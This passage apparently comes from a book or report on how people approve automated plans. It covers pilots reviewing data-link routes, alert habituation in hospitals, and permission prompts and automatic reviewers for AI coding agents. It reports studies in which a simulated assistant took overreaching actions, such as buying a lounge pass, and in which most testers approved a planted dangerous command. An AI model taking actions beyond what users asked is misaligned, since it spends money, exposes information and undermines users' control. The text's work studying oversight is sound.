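One pilot whom Layton and colleagues describe in detail had the automatic version. He compared the suggested route with the original in time, fuel and turbulence before he looked at the weather. He then sketched a western route, found moderate turbulence on its last third, rejected it and accepted the suggested eastern route. In the debriefing, he said he would have preferred to go west.

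The other pilot had the on-request version. He glanced at the weather, asked for a route with no turbulence or precipitation, and got the same eastern suggestion. He then studied the weather further and sketched a western route. He too found moderate turbulence on it, but he raised the aircraft's altitude on that leg. He sketched a second western route, spent considerable time comparing both with the developing weather, and chose the first. He noted that he might have to change it later.

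Both pilots developed an alternative route and found turbulence on it. The pilot who refused the poor plan treated the turbulence as a problem he could fix, and he also considered how the weather might change, which the software had left out. The other pilot dropped the alternative because of the turbulence.

Looking at the weather first helps, but it is not always enough. On the flight from Portland, one pilot with the on-request version looked at the radar and decided to go north before asking the computer for anything. When it suggested a northern route, he said it was about what he had in mind, and he accepted it after checking its turbulence, precipitation, time and fuel. He had decided on a direction but not on how far to stay from the storm. The suggestion matched his direction, which may have made the rest of it seem right as well.

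Refusing a sound suggestion means giving up its advantages. On the flight to New Orleans, the computer's northern route was the shortest way round an isolated storm, but the storm was moving slowly northeast. Pilots normally prefer to pass on the upwind side of a storm, which here meant going south. The southern route took three minutes longer and used 368 pounds (about 2 percent) more fuel. Ten of the 30 pilots thought the extra safety margin was worth it. One of them, the pilot who had improved the western route to San Antonio, had first asked the computer twice and got the northern route both times. Layton and colleagues did not count either choice as an error, since pilots could reasonably disagree about how much fuel and time the added safety was worth.

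## What happens when approval is asked for often

In ordinary service, an operator approves far more plans than the pilots in these experiments did, and nearly all of them are sound.

Suppose one plan in a thousand is unsuitable. A pilot who approves every plan without reading it is right 999 times in a thousand, and he has about an even chance of answering 690 prompts before the first unsuitable plan arrives. Even then he may not learn of his error, because a storm in the plane's path may weaken or a controller may correct the route. He learns from experience not to read the plans, because reading takes effort every time and approving them unread seems to do no harm.

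Approvers can also come to pay less attention without deciding to. This is habituation, and it happens when people often see a prompt that rarely matters to them.

### Security warnings

Eye movements show habituation fairly directly. In one experiment, volunteers in a brain scanner viewed 260 warnings a day for five days. Their eyes rested on an average of 9.1 points per warning on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth, and the response in visual areas of the brain weakened as warnings were repeated. Attention partly recovered overnight. The experiment did not test whether the volunteers would have obeyed the warnings.

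In a field experiment, 102 students installed phone apps over 15 weekdays. The researchers told them to reject any app that asked for one of four permissions, such as deleting photos or charging a credit card, and quizzed them to make sure they knew the list. The students saw fewer than five warnings a day. Those whose warnings always had the same design rejected 87 percent of the risky apps at the start and 55 percent three weeks later.

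More than a third of those warnings listed a forbidden permission, so attention can fade even when bad requests are common. But the apps were safe, and students who ignored a warning probably saw no harm come of it. Some may also have tired of the experiment.

Prompts that nobody needs to read can weaken attention to the ones that matter. *The Fog of Warnings* reports three experiments, two in the field and one with brain imaging, on how habituation to ordinary notifications carries over to security warnings. It notes that this may happen even when people can consciously tell the two apart. If the same is true in a cockpit, frequent routine messages could make a pilot less attentive to one that would route the plane into a storm.

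### Medication alerts in hospitals

When a physician orders a drug electronically, the software may show an alert about an allergy, the dose or another drug the patient takes. The physician can change the order or override the alert. Frequent overrides show how people treat a prompt they see often. They are not a sign of too much trust in the computer, because here the physician makes the plan and the computer checks it, the reverse of the storm route example.

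*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found average override rates from 46.2 to 96.2 percent. The share of overrides that evaluators judged appropriate ranged from 29.4 to 100 percent. In one of these studies, by Wong and colleagues, prescribers overrode 93 percent of dose alerts, and 89 percent of these overrides were appropriate.

*Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* reports that prescribers overrode 3,221 of 4,120 kidney alerts (78 percent) over three years. Researchers examined the records behind 289 of the overrides and found only 85 (29 percent) appropriate. These prescribers overrode a smaller share of alerts than those in Wong's study, but far more of their overrides were inappropriate, as a proportion of those reviewed.

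The 544 prescribers who triggered 20 or fewer kidney alerts overrode an average of 70 percent of them. The 40 who triggered more overrode 90.5 percent. Habituation would produce this pattern, but those 40 may also have treated more patients whose kidney disease they already knew about. People also override alerts when they see them infrequently. The hospital system's 1,718 prescribers triggered 197,288 alerts of all kinds in the three years, or about three a month each.

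Physicians are right to override many alerts. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* counted 39,286 alerts on 374,133 medication orders, about one order in ten. Researchers reviewed 382 of the alerts and found 28 (7 percent) clinically relevant. They had chosen drugs whose alerts physicians often overrode, so the share of relevant alerts overall is probably higher.

### What an approval rate can show

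If one plan in a thousand is unsuitable, a perfectly careful pilot approves 99.9 percent of plans and a pilot who reads nothing approves 100 percent. Distinguishing the two by their approval rates would take a very long record. To find out whether people are careless, researchers have to know which plans deserved refusal, either by examining cases afterwards, as the hospital researchers did, or by planting a bad plan.

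AI coding agents write software by running commands and changing files on the user's computer. Many ask permission before each command or change, so a user may have to approve dozens of small plans in an hour. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93 percent of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97 percent.

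Anthropic takes this high a rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex, though it accepts that most of the commands are probably safe. The rate is weak evidence of reflexive approval, because at OpenAI an AI reviewer that examines every request approved an even larger share. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can do little damage. The other 720 would have needed a person's approval. The AI reviewer approved 713 of them and refused 7.

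The automatic reviewer approved 99 percent of the requests in the snapshot, and it refused 90 percent of the overreaching actions in OpenAI's artificial test cases. The snapshot is an example of how rare unsuitable plans can be. A person who agreed with the reviewer would have answered 720 prompts to refuse seven.

Claude Code can also ask users to approve a whole plan before it starts work. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 percent of these plans, so they are not approving everything they see. Users who reject a plan may only want changes to it, and approving a plan is a different kind of decision from approving a command.

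### How developers treat permission prompts

One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through repeated approval prompts without looking at them closely, and another sometimes bypassed them immediately. Participants also judged the same permission differently depending on the task and the permission's scope, and several preferred to limit the agent to a particular file or folder.

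Anthropic reports that by June 2026 nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules allow any program in a language such as Python to run, which in practice permits almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

People also change their settings as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarizes an earlier Anthropic study, which found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its work steps compared with 5 percent for new users.

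These users had moved from management by consent to management by exception. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, and the higher rate of interruptions supports that. Management by exception also requires users to notice trouble while the agent is working and decide when to step in, which Dekker and Woods's controllers found difficult. Part of the difference may have existed from the start, since people who go on to use an agent 750 times are probably more comfortable with it than those who give up early.

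Automatic approval sometimes leads to harm. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how agents handle files, examined 290 reports and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let actions run without approval, which the study attributes to the hundreds of prompts per session that users would otherwise have to answer. In 31 cases the prompt gave too little information. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. The reports do not show how often automatic approval leads to harm, because nobody reports the sessions that went well.

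### A dangerous command among routine ones

Planting a bad request tests approval much better than counting approvals does. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for what they understood to be a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it.

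Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. This is consistent with habituation, but Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared. If it did not, the testers who saw it late may have differed from those who saw it early, for example by clicking faster.

The early figure is more surprising, because about 83 percent of testers approved a dangerous command before the session's own prompts could have tired them much. They may have brought a habit of approving prompts from other work, misunderstood the command, or cared little about a test environment that contained none of their own files. Developers working on their own projects might do better, though probably not well enough to make the prompts a reliable safeguard.

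Anthropic published the result to support a change to its product called auto mode, an automatic check that blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, agreed that constant confirmations do not make people behave safely, but pointed out that auto mode would still have let 11 percent of the commands through.

Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the planted command test, because users had chosen their own mode and the sample contained only flagged sessions.

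### People with little else to do

People can do considerably better than 13.6 percent. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and purchases. The assistant took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or posting publicly that the user was traveling.

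One group had to approve every action. A second group saw only the actions a model referred to them, which included all seven that went too far. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money.

| | Approved every action (34 people) | A model screened first (44 people) | Set their own rules (35 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
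| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time per person | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds, with setting the rules |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |

People who approved every action spent about 8 seconds on each prompt and stopped 60 percent of the overreach. They had advantages that Anthropic's testers lacked: the prompts described each action in plain language, more than a third of the actions were overreach, and supervising was their only task. But the test was harder in one respect, because some of the overreach looked helpful. For example, 30 of the 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would appreciate.

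The second group saw eight fewer harmless prompts and spent longer on each of the rest (about 12 seconds), but did not refuse more of the overreaching requests. So cutting out routine requests does not necessarily make people stricter about the others. But nobody saw more than 18 prompts, which left little time to habituate, so the result may not carry over to someone who answers hundreds.

The third group did worst, even though they had written the rules themselves. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them, and then approved 133 of the 199 overreaching actions they were asked about. Perhaps they felt they had already taken the precaution by setting a rule. The comparison is slightly uneven because Yan kept recruiting for this group after the random assignment had ended. At the end, participants in all three groups reported similarly high control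 over the assistant.

### What developers use in place of constant prompts

Developers of coding agents have mostly tried to make them ask for approval less often. The simplest way is to restrict what the agent can reach, so that a mistake does little damage and most actions need no approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that running commands in a sandbox without asking cut approval prompts in Claude Code by 84 percent. It adds that the coding assistants Codex and GitHub Copilot follow the same pattern. When Codex needs to leave its sandbox, the user can approve the action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*.

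Both companies now also let a second model answer most of the remaining requests. In Trębacz and colleagues' snapshot, Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the seven refusals, and three of the 10,000 actions ended with a question to the user. They estimate that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with the automatic reviewer than under manual approval. They also warn that the reviewer does not guarantee security.

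In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier model checks commands before they run and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Claude then looks for another route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans in August 2026, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

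A larger share of the few remaining prompts should matter than before, which removes one cause of inattention. Neither company's article reports whether users read these prompts more carefully.

### Reviewing the finished code

When nobody approves the individual commands, people mainly check the finished work instead. Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, a proposal that a colleague can comment on, approve or send back before it becomes part of the product. One pull request may replace hundreds of permission prompts, but it takes much longer to read than a prompt, and agents can produce a great many pull requests.

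Reviewers seem to become more lenient towards agents' code as they see more of it. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents in public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 percent in the later half. The average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of a reviewer's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

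Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload is the most likely explanation, but they cannot rule out that the agents' code improved. Approval of human-written code in the same projects did not rise over the period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. But that comparison can't separate habituation from better code. Neither can the fall in comments, since better code would also draw fewer comments. Their best evidence is that approval followed a reviewer's own experience more closely than the calendar date. If better code were the only cause, new and experienced reviewers should have begun approving more at about the same time.

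Review is also becoming less thorough for code that people write themselves. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organizations. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those written with AI. By June 2026, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36 percent of their early-2024 level for code written with AI and to 46 percent for the rest.

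### Twice the code and no more reversals

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers to double their output with AI. Its data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

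The number of people reviewing code grew much more slowly than the amount of code, and each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Nearly all the lost human reviews had written comments. Those reviews fell from 39 to 21 percent of pull requests, while approvals without a comment stayed at about half.

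Yet the share of changes that developers later undid fell slightly. If human review had been stopping many serious faults, one might expect more of them to reach the product once review decreased.

Several things could explain why this didn't happen. The automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch. Human reviewers may never have caught many faults of the kind that lead to a revert, in which case the company lost little protection. Or the product may contain faults that nobody has found yet. It isn't possible to tell from the study which explanation is right, because human review fell while automated review, the tools and the code were all changing.

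Reverts are also a narrow measure, because developers often repair a fault with a further change and leave the original in place. He and colleagues looked for such repairs and found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature, but they call this check coarse. They conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, but note that reverts and quick fixes miss some defects, outages and code that has become hard to maintain. Even at a steady failure rate, more changes mean more failures. By their estimate, reverts per developer rose about 1.4 times as AI use grew, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests.

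The growth in silent approvals does not prove that reviewers stopped reading, since a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has no reason to comment. At this company, AI-written changes were about as likely to get a human review as other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, and they drew about 9 percent more human comments. The company's reviewers had less time for all changes, but they do not seem to have reviewed agents' code less strictly than other code.

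### Signing in bulk

The time spent on each approval can reveal a lack of review that the approval rate doesn't show. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a system at the American health insurer Cigna that compared patients' diagnoses with the tests and procedures the company would pay for. When the two did not match, the claim went to a company doctor to sign the denial. According to internal documents, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said it took about ten seconds to submit 50 at a time.

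Cigna's doctors spent about 1.2 seconds on each of 300,000 decisions, or about 100 hours in total, so they could not have read the patients' records. Signing was still an overt act, and no denial took effect without a signature. The figures do not show how many of the denials were wrong. Cigna disputed the account and said that the system speeds up payment for common, low-cost tests and treatments.

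Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that the law classes as high-risk, such as those employers use to screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, decide not to follow it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organizations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

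For some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the Act generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The Act sets no minimum time for a decision and no limit on how many decisions one person may approve in a day.

These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them. They now apply from December 2, 2027, to high-risk uses that the Act lists, including recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

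## Ways to make the act include a check

Designers can make careless approval less likely by changing what the pilot sees before he presses the key, or by asking him for something he can't easily supply without thinking about the plan.

### The storm route with and without a preview

Suppose the storm route arrives in a cockpit as text, with only a "load" key. The pilot reads a string of waypoint names, recognizes some of them, and presses the key. If that press also makes the route active, the aircraft starts to turn. To find the storm before pressing the key, the pilot would have had to work out where each waypoint lies, keep the path in mind, and compare it with the radar picture, which takes much longer than pressing the key.

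Cockpit software could draw the proposed route as a dashed line over the weather radar on the navigation map before letting the pilot load it. If the route crosses a storm, the pilot sees the line run through a red patch and doesn't have to picture the path or remember where the storm was. Hahn and Hansman's pilots immediately rejected every clearance into weather when they saw the route this way.

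A preview helps people catch unsuitable plans by making plans easier to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on protecting people from manipulative chatbots, cites five studies with 731 participants. In these studies, explanations of an AI's advice reduced overreliance only when checking the advice took less effort than doing the task unaided.

Adding a drawing also saves time when a clearance has several instructions. *DataComm* (Gallimore, Shingledecker and Tsang, 2013) compared text clearances with text plus graphics in tests for the FAA. Pilots took about 6 seconds to interpret a single instruction in either format. Based on the trend lines, three instructions took about 11 seconds with text alone and 8 with graphics, and six took about 19 and 11. Pilots also interpreted more clearances correctly with graphics. These tests measured how well pilots understood a clearance, which is only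 part of judging whether it suits the flight.

A preview can show only what is on the map. The radar picture shows where the storm is now, but the aircraft may not reach it for 20 minutes. The map's scale also matters, as it did for the pilots in Layton and colleagues' study on the flight from Portland.

Pilots may also trust a map that is wrong. Van Gent, in *Situation Awareness and Ergonomics Design Issues*, describes an experiment in which ten crews flew a simulator between Amsterdam and London. During one flight, the map shifted and no longer matched the aircraft's real position. Only two crews discovered this by themselves, and the faster one took eight minutes. The crews' eye movements changed around the time of the shift, so they had probably noticed something odd without identifying it. A preview on that map would have shown the route in the wrong place.

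### Marking what has changed

The flight management system (FMS) holds both the active route and the pending one, so it can compare them and highlight whatever the pending route adds, removes or changes. The pilot then reads the highlighted items instead of searching several pages.

Marking is meant to reveal changes that the pilot did not expect, which the pilots in Olson and Sarter's study were most likely to miss. If a runway change also deleted a height restriction, the pilot would see a line reading "deleted: 10,000 feet or above". The crews who took off from Teterboro without their departure procedure could have seen the procedure marked as removed.

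Marking changes helps much less with the storm route, because the whole path is new and the software highlights all of it, regardless of the weather. A pilot also can't tell from the highlighting whether a change is right. The crew near San Francisco who overlooked two missing waypoints in 2017 would have seen them marked, but would still have had to find out whether the controller meant to leave them out.

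The main drawback of marking changes is the attention it demands from pilots. A new route can alter the estimated time and fuel at every later waypoint, and marking all of those changes would make the one important deletion hard to notice. Pilots who see many harmless changes marked will probably stop reading the marks. If the designer marks only important changes, he has to predict which ones those are.

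The flashing in Hahn and Hansman's drawn clearances was a kind of marking, but it always appeared with the drawing, so their results can't show how much the flashing itself helped. Some of their pilots thought they could still overlook a runway change, which suggests that marks should appear together in one place.

### Loading and executing as separate steps

Previews and marks are useful only if the pilot sees them while he can still stop the change. Separate load and execute steps give him that time, because he can discard a loaded route before executing it.

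This arrangement can catch both unsuitable plans and transfer errors, because the pilot looks at what the FMS will fly rather than at the message. Seeing the loaded route on the map probably alerted Hahn and Hansman's pilots to the storms they had missed at first.

The extra keypress takes little time, but the review takes longer. The second step also makes a new error possible, because a pilot can load a route, forget to execute it, and fly straight on while the controller expects a turn. The second press adds little if the pilot makes it out of habit after the first, which is Norman's objection to confirmations. It did not prevent the captain's error at Cali.

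The timing of the pilot's reply also matters. If he sends wilco ("will comply") first and finds the storm during his review, he has to withdraw his acceptance, and the controller may already have planned other traffic around it. The crews in Johnson and colleagues' study could avoid this by loading a route before they answered.

### Why the FAA review advised against loading the autopilot panel

Rehmann advised in 1997 that clearances be passed directly to the flight management system (FMS) but not to the autopilot's mode control panel. Crews in van Gent's 1995 study liked FMS loading because they could view a proposed route on the navigation display. They may not get to check a heading sent to the panel in this way, because if the autopilot is already following the panel's heading, the aircraft turns as soon as the number changes.

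The main objection was that direct loading lets the pilot handling messages take over the flying without a handover. Normally, that pilot reads out a new heading and the other sets it on the panel, so both deal with the number before the aircraft turns. With direct loading, the first pilot presses a key, and the other may find out only when the aircraft starts to bank.

Rehmann adds that there were no procedures to make sure both pilots knew about the clearance. He also calls for research into which kinds of information should be loaded directly and how loading affects each pilot's awareness.

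The advice rests mostly on pilots' opinions. Van Gent's slides describe what appears to be the same 1995 study, in which nine crews each flew six flights. The researchers tested automatic loading of radio frequencies, FMS data and panel settings, and two ways of informing the flying pilot. The crews' ratings show what they found acceptable, but not whether panel loading let more bad clearances through. Knox and Scanlon's crews had taken the opposite view. The argument about who is flying is stronger than the ratings because it follows from how crews divide their work.

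### A second person's confirmation

Some systems require one person to propose or load the plan and a second person to confirm it before it takes effect. The second person can catch any error they are in a position to see, but confirming the plan interrupts their other work.

How much a second reviewer helps depends on whether the two people judge the plan separately. Suppose each of two pilots, working alone, would catch 60 percent of unsuitable routes. If their misses are independent, both pilots miss 16 percent of the unsuitable routes (0.4 × 0.4), so together they catch 84 percent. If the second pilot always agrees with the first, they catch only 60 percent. Real crews probably fall between these figures because they share displays, training and expectations.

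At Cali, the flight management system didn't enforce the airline's rule that the other pilot approve a change. Requiring the other pilot to press a second key could have made the captain wait, though the other pilot might have pressed it just as quickly.

Automation can also remove an informal second check. Rehmann describes a 1996 simulation in which a digitized voice read data link messages aloud. The flying pilot looked at the message display less often and more briefly, but the other pilot read messages out less often, and the crew took longer to respond. Although the flying pilot could still hear the clearance, the crew may have lost the moment when one pilot says it to the other and either can question it.

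### Entering one critical value by hand

A designer can let the computer load the plan but ask the operator to type in one important value, which the software compares with the plan. This takes much less work than retyping the whole plan. A typing mistake also stops the plan rather than changing it, because the software uses the typed value only for comparison. In ordinary data entry, a pilot who mistypes a waypoint while entering a route changes the route.

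The value a person enters must come from a source other than the plan. When the clearance sent a pilot bound for LaGuardia to Teterboro, software could have caught the mismatch if he had typed the destination from his own flight papers, but not if he had copied it from the message. The Therac-25 lost this kind of comparison when its manufacturer let operators copy treatment values with the return key.

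The same method could catch some bad medical orders. Requiring nurses to enter the intended duration might have exposed the error in the albumin infusions that the record system made too short, if they knew the duration from the doctor or the treatment protocol rather than from the screen.

False alarms limit how often a designer can ask people to type a comparison value. In San Diego, before the link, pumps had a wrong rate for about one infusion in 27. If nurses mistyped the comparison value that often, the same share of infusions would stop needlessly, and staff might start to treat every mismatch as a typing error. The method would also help little with the storm route, because no single waypoint or height would reveal the thunderstorm.

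### Deciding before seeing the advice

For the storm route, asking the pilot for a judgement would be more useful than asking him for a value. The software could hold back its route until he had said which side of the storm he would choose. Designs like this are called cognitive forcing functions. They interrupt a quick decision to make a person think it through, for instance by having him wait or commit to his own answer before he sees the computer's. Medicine used the idea earlier, in checklists and in pauses for doctors to reconsider a diagnosis.

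*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied cognitive forcing to AI advice. Participants saw photographs of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI advised them, but in a quarter of cases it failed to recognize the ingredient they should have removed.

Some participants saw the advice at once, with an explanation and, in one version, a note when the AI was uncertain. Others used one of three forcing designs:

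- They clicked a button if they wanted to see the advice.
- They made their own choice first and could change it after seeing the advice.
- They waited 30 seconds while a message said that the AI was processing the image.

Another group had no AI. The analysis covered 199 people recruited online, who each used two of the designs. The table shows what they did when the AI was wrong.

| When the AI was wrong | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs | No AI |
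|---|---|---|---|
| Followed its choice of ingredient to remove | 64% | 48% | – |
| Removed the right ingredient | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Followed its whole suggestion | 30% | 26% | – |
| Got both choices right | 3% | 9% | 18% |

The forcing designs clearly helped people choose which ingredient to remove, but the drop in how often they followed the whole suggestion, from 30 to 26 percent, was not statistically significant. People with no AI still did best when the AI's advice was wrong, so forcing undid only part of the harm from bad advice. Across all the questions, including those where the AI was right, people with the AI scored about the same with forcing (33 percent) as without it (35 percent), and about twice as well as people with no AI.

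Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. The less they trusted or liked a design, the better they tended to do when the AI was wrong. Measured on the whole decision, these designs significantly helped only people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. A design could therefore be least effective for the people most inclined to accept advice without checking it.

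### A short delay

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the benefit came from the 30-second wait. That wait also came before the advice. Many approval prompts could more easily add a delay after the plan appears, keeping the approve key inactive for a few seconds. This would stop an instant, habitual press, but people could spend the time looking at something else. A delay before the advice at least gives them a reason to start on the problem themselves.

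Delays also add up. A 30-second delay on each of the 720 requests in OpenAI's snapshot would total six hours, mostly spent on harmless actions. Even a single delay would use up about a quarter of the roughly two minutes that crews in Johnson and colleagues' study had before a new route branched off.

Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, tested six obstacles to using a chatbot on 24 people doing short writing tasks. In one, people had to draft their own answer before the chatbot replied. In another, they could read the reply only while holding down four keys at the corners of the keyboard. Chen and Gero also considered making people wait a long time for each reply, but dropped the idea because it seemed out of proportion to a short exchange and might feel like a punishment.

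All six obstacles increased people's workload and the time they took, and made them feel that the writing was more their own. The added effort helped when it went into forming or interpreting an answer, and got in the way when it went into operating the interface. The study did not measure whether people caught more of the chatbot's errors, and people can feel responsible for a text without having checked it.

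### Giving a reason for each decision

Asking people to explain their decision has produced some of the strongest recent results. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) gave students eight AI suggestions for improving a proposal they had written for a data science course. Four were deliberately flawed, including one that cited an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references. The researchers randomly assigned 65 students to accept or reject each suggestion with a click, and 64 to also write a short reason.

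Students who only clicked accepted 65 percent of the flawed suggestions, while those who wrote reasons accepted 41 percent. Acceptance of sound suggestions did not fall (81 percent with clicks and 86 percent with reasons), so the students who wrote reasons were not simply more reluctant to accept any suggestion.

Clicking alone seems to have had little effect. Of the students who had to decide on each suggestion separately, 31 percent accepted all eight, compared with 32 percent of those who could accept them all at once. Of the students who had to give reasons, 16 percent accepted all eight, though the difference from 31 percent could be due to chance (P = 0.07).

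Writing reasons raised the median time from about 2 minutes to 5, or from 15 to 37 seconds per suggestion, among students who did not accept everything. Many of the reasons for accepting flawed suggestions were thin, such as "it's reasonable" or "extra evidence always nice". The exercise still helped, but half the suggestions were flawed. If students had to justify hundreds of sound suggestions for every flawed one, they might paste the same sentence each time, as some did here.

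### Experiments in which forcing did not help

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied a situation closer to plan approval in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. Their 214 participants reviewed an AI's plan for a writing task and the draft it produced. Three of the five tasks contained planted errors. One group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, a second considered what would happen if an important step changed or failed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

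According to the abstract, the questions about assumptions were the most effective at reducing overreliance. That group accepted fewer faulty outputs than the group considering changed steps. But no forcing group differed significantly from the group that had no extra questions, so the experiment doesn't establish that any of the designs was better than using none.

In a further analysis that adjusted for differences between participants, feedback was less accurate with the assumption questions than with no questions. But tasks with errors also appeared easier than tasks without them, the opposite of the raw results, so the scoring may have been reversed by mistake. Participants found the two exercises together more helpful than either alone, but the combination did not measurably reduce overreliance.

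*AI Watchdog* cites another null result. In an experiment where 373 participants judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, three forcing designs did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give to language models, notes that forcing functions may make automation bias worse in some settings.

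The difference may be whether people had a way to find the error. Participants in Buçinca and colleagues' study could see the bread or rice in the photograph. Someone who cannot independently judge a patient's risk gains little from being told to think harder about it. A pilot who has to commit to a side of the storm before seeing the computer's route can look at his radar, so the design is more likely to work for him, though none of these experiments tested pilots.

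### What aviation guidance recommends for AI

*Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), guidance from the European air traffic organization Eurocontrol, first deals with who is in charge. It sets out six categories defined by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). In the lowest two, 1A and 1B, AI supports a person's own work. A 2A system completes tasks when the operator asks, while a 2B system can also take the initiative and negotiate. In 3A and 3B, the AI runs the operation, and a person can intervene only in 3A.

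These categories help show where a preview, a delay or a second approver would fit, though they don't specify any of these designs. The paper describes a prototype that helps a crew choose a new destination when the weather worsens. The crew stays in charge and works out the solution with the AI, so a designer can attach a preview or a request for the crew's own judgement to that decision. Another prototype, for airport control towers, can take certain actions unless the controller vetoes them. A separate execute step would turn those actions into management by consent.

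*Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* also argues that pilots will not be able to follow an AI's reasoning unless the system explains it. Explanations may be necessary, but participants in Buçinca and colleagues' study had them and still followed 64 percent of the wrong recommendations when the advice appeared immediately.

Current operating instructions are more specific about the act. IATA's rule for Gander's airspace recommends separate steps, with crews loading, reviewing and executing a new route before they send wilco. A crew following it would see the storm route on the map, if their aircraft can display it, before telling the controller that they will fly it.

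## Weighing the errors caught against the work and errors added

A cockpit design that catches more unsuitable routes may still do more harm overall if it leads pilots to mistype good ones. One way to compare designs is to count the plans that take effect in a harmful form, either because they were wrong from the start or because they went wrong on the way into the computer. The count needs four quantities:

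- *p* is the share of plans that are unsuitable when they arrive.
- *d* is the detection rate, the share of unsuitable plans that the operator notices before they take effect.
- *e* is the rate of transfer errors, the share of plans that typing or loading alters on the way into the computer.
- *c* is the share of transfer errors that the operator catches before the plan takes effect.

When both kinds of error are rare, harmful executions per plan come to about

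*p*(1 − *d*) + *e*(1 − *c*)

The first term covers unsuitable plans that nobody noticed, and the second covers transfer errors that nobody caught. The sum is slightly too high because it counts a plan with both faults twice. It also gives every uncaught error the same weight, although some may do little harm, for example if a storm weakens or a mistyped waypoint lies close to the right one.

*Human versus automation in responding to failures* gives a fuller test for deciding whether a person or a machine should watch for failures. The test also takes into account false alarms and the benefits and harms of right and wrong decisions. These matter here too, but the simple count is enough for a first comparison of typing with loading.

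### Typing and loading 10,000 routes

Suppose crews receive 10,000 new routes, of which 0.5 percent, or 50, are unsuitable. Typing alters 1 percent of the routes, and pilots catch 80 percent of those errors. Loading alters 0.1 percent, and pilots catch none. All of these values are assumptions. The 1 percent for typing is within the wide range of error rates that hospitals have recorded for infusion pumps, but the 0.1 percent for loading is little more than a guess.

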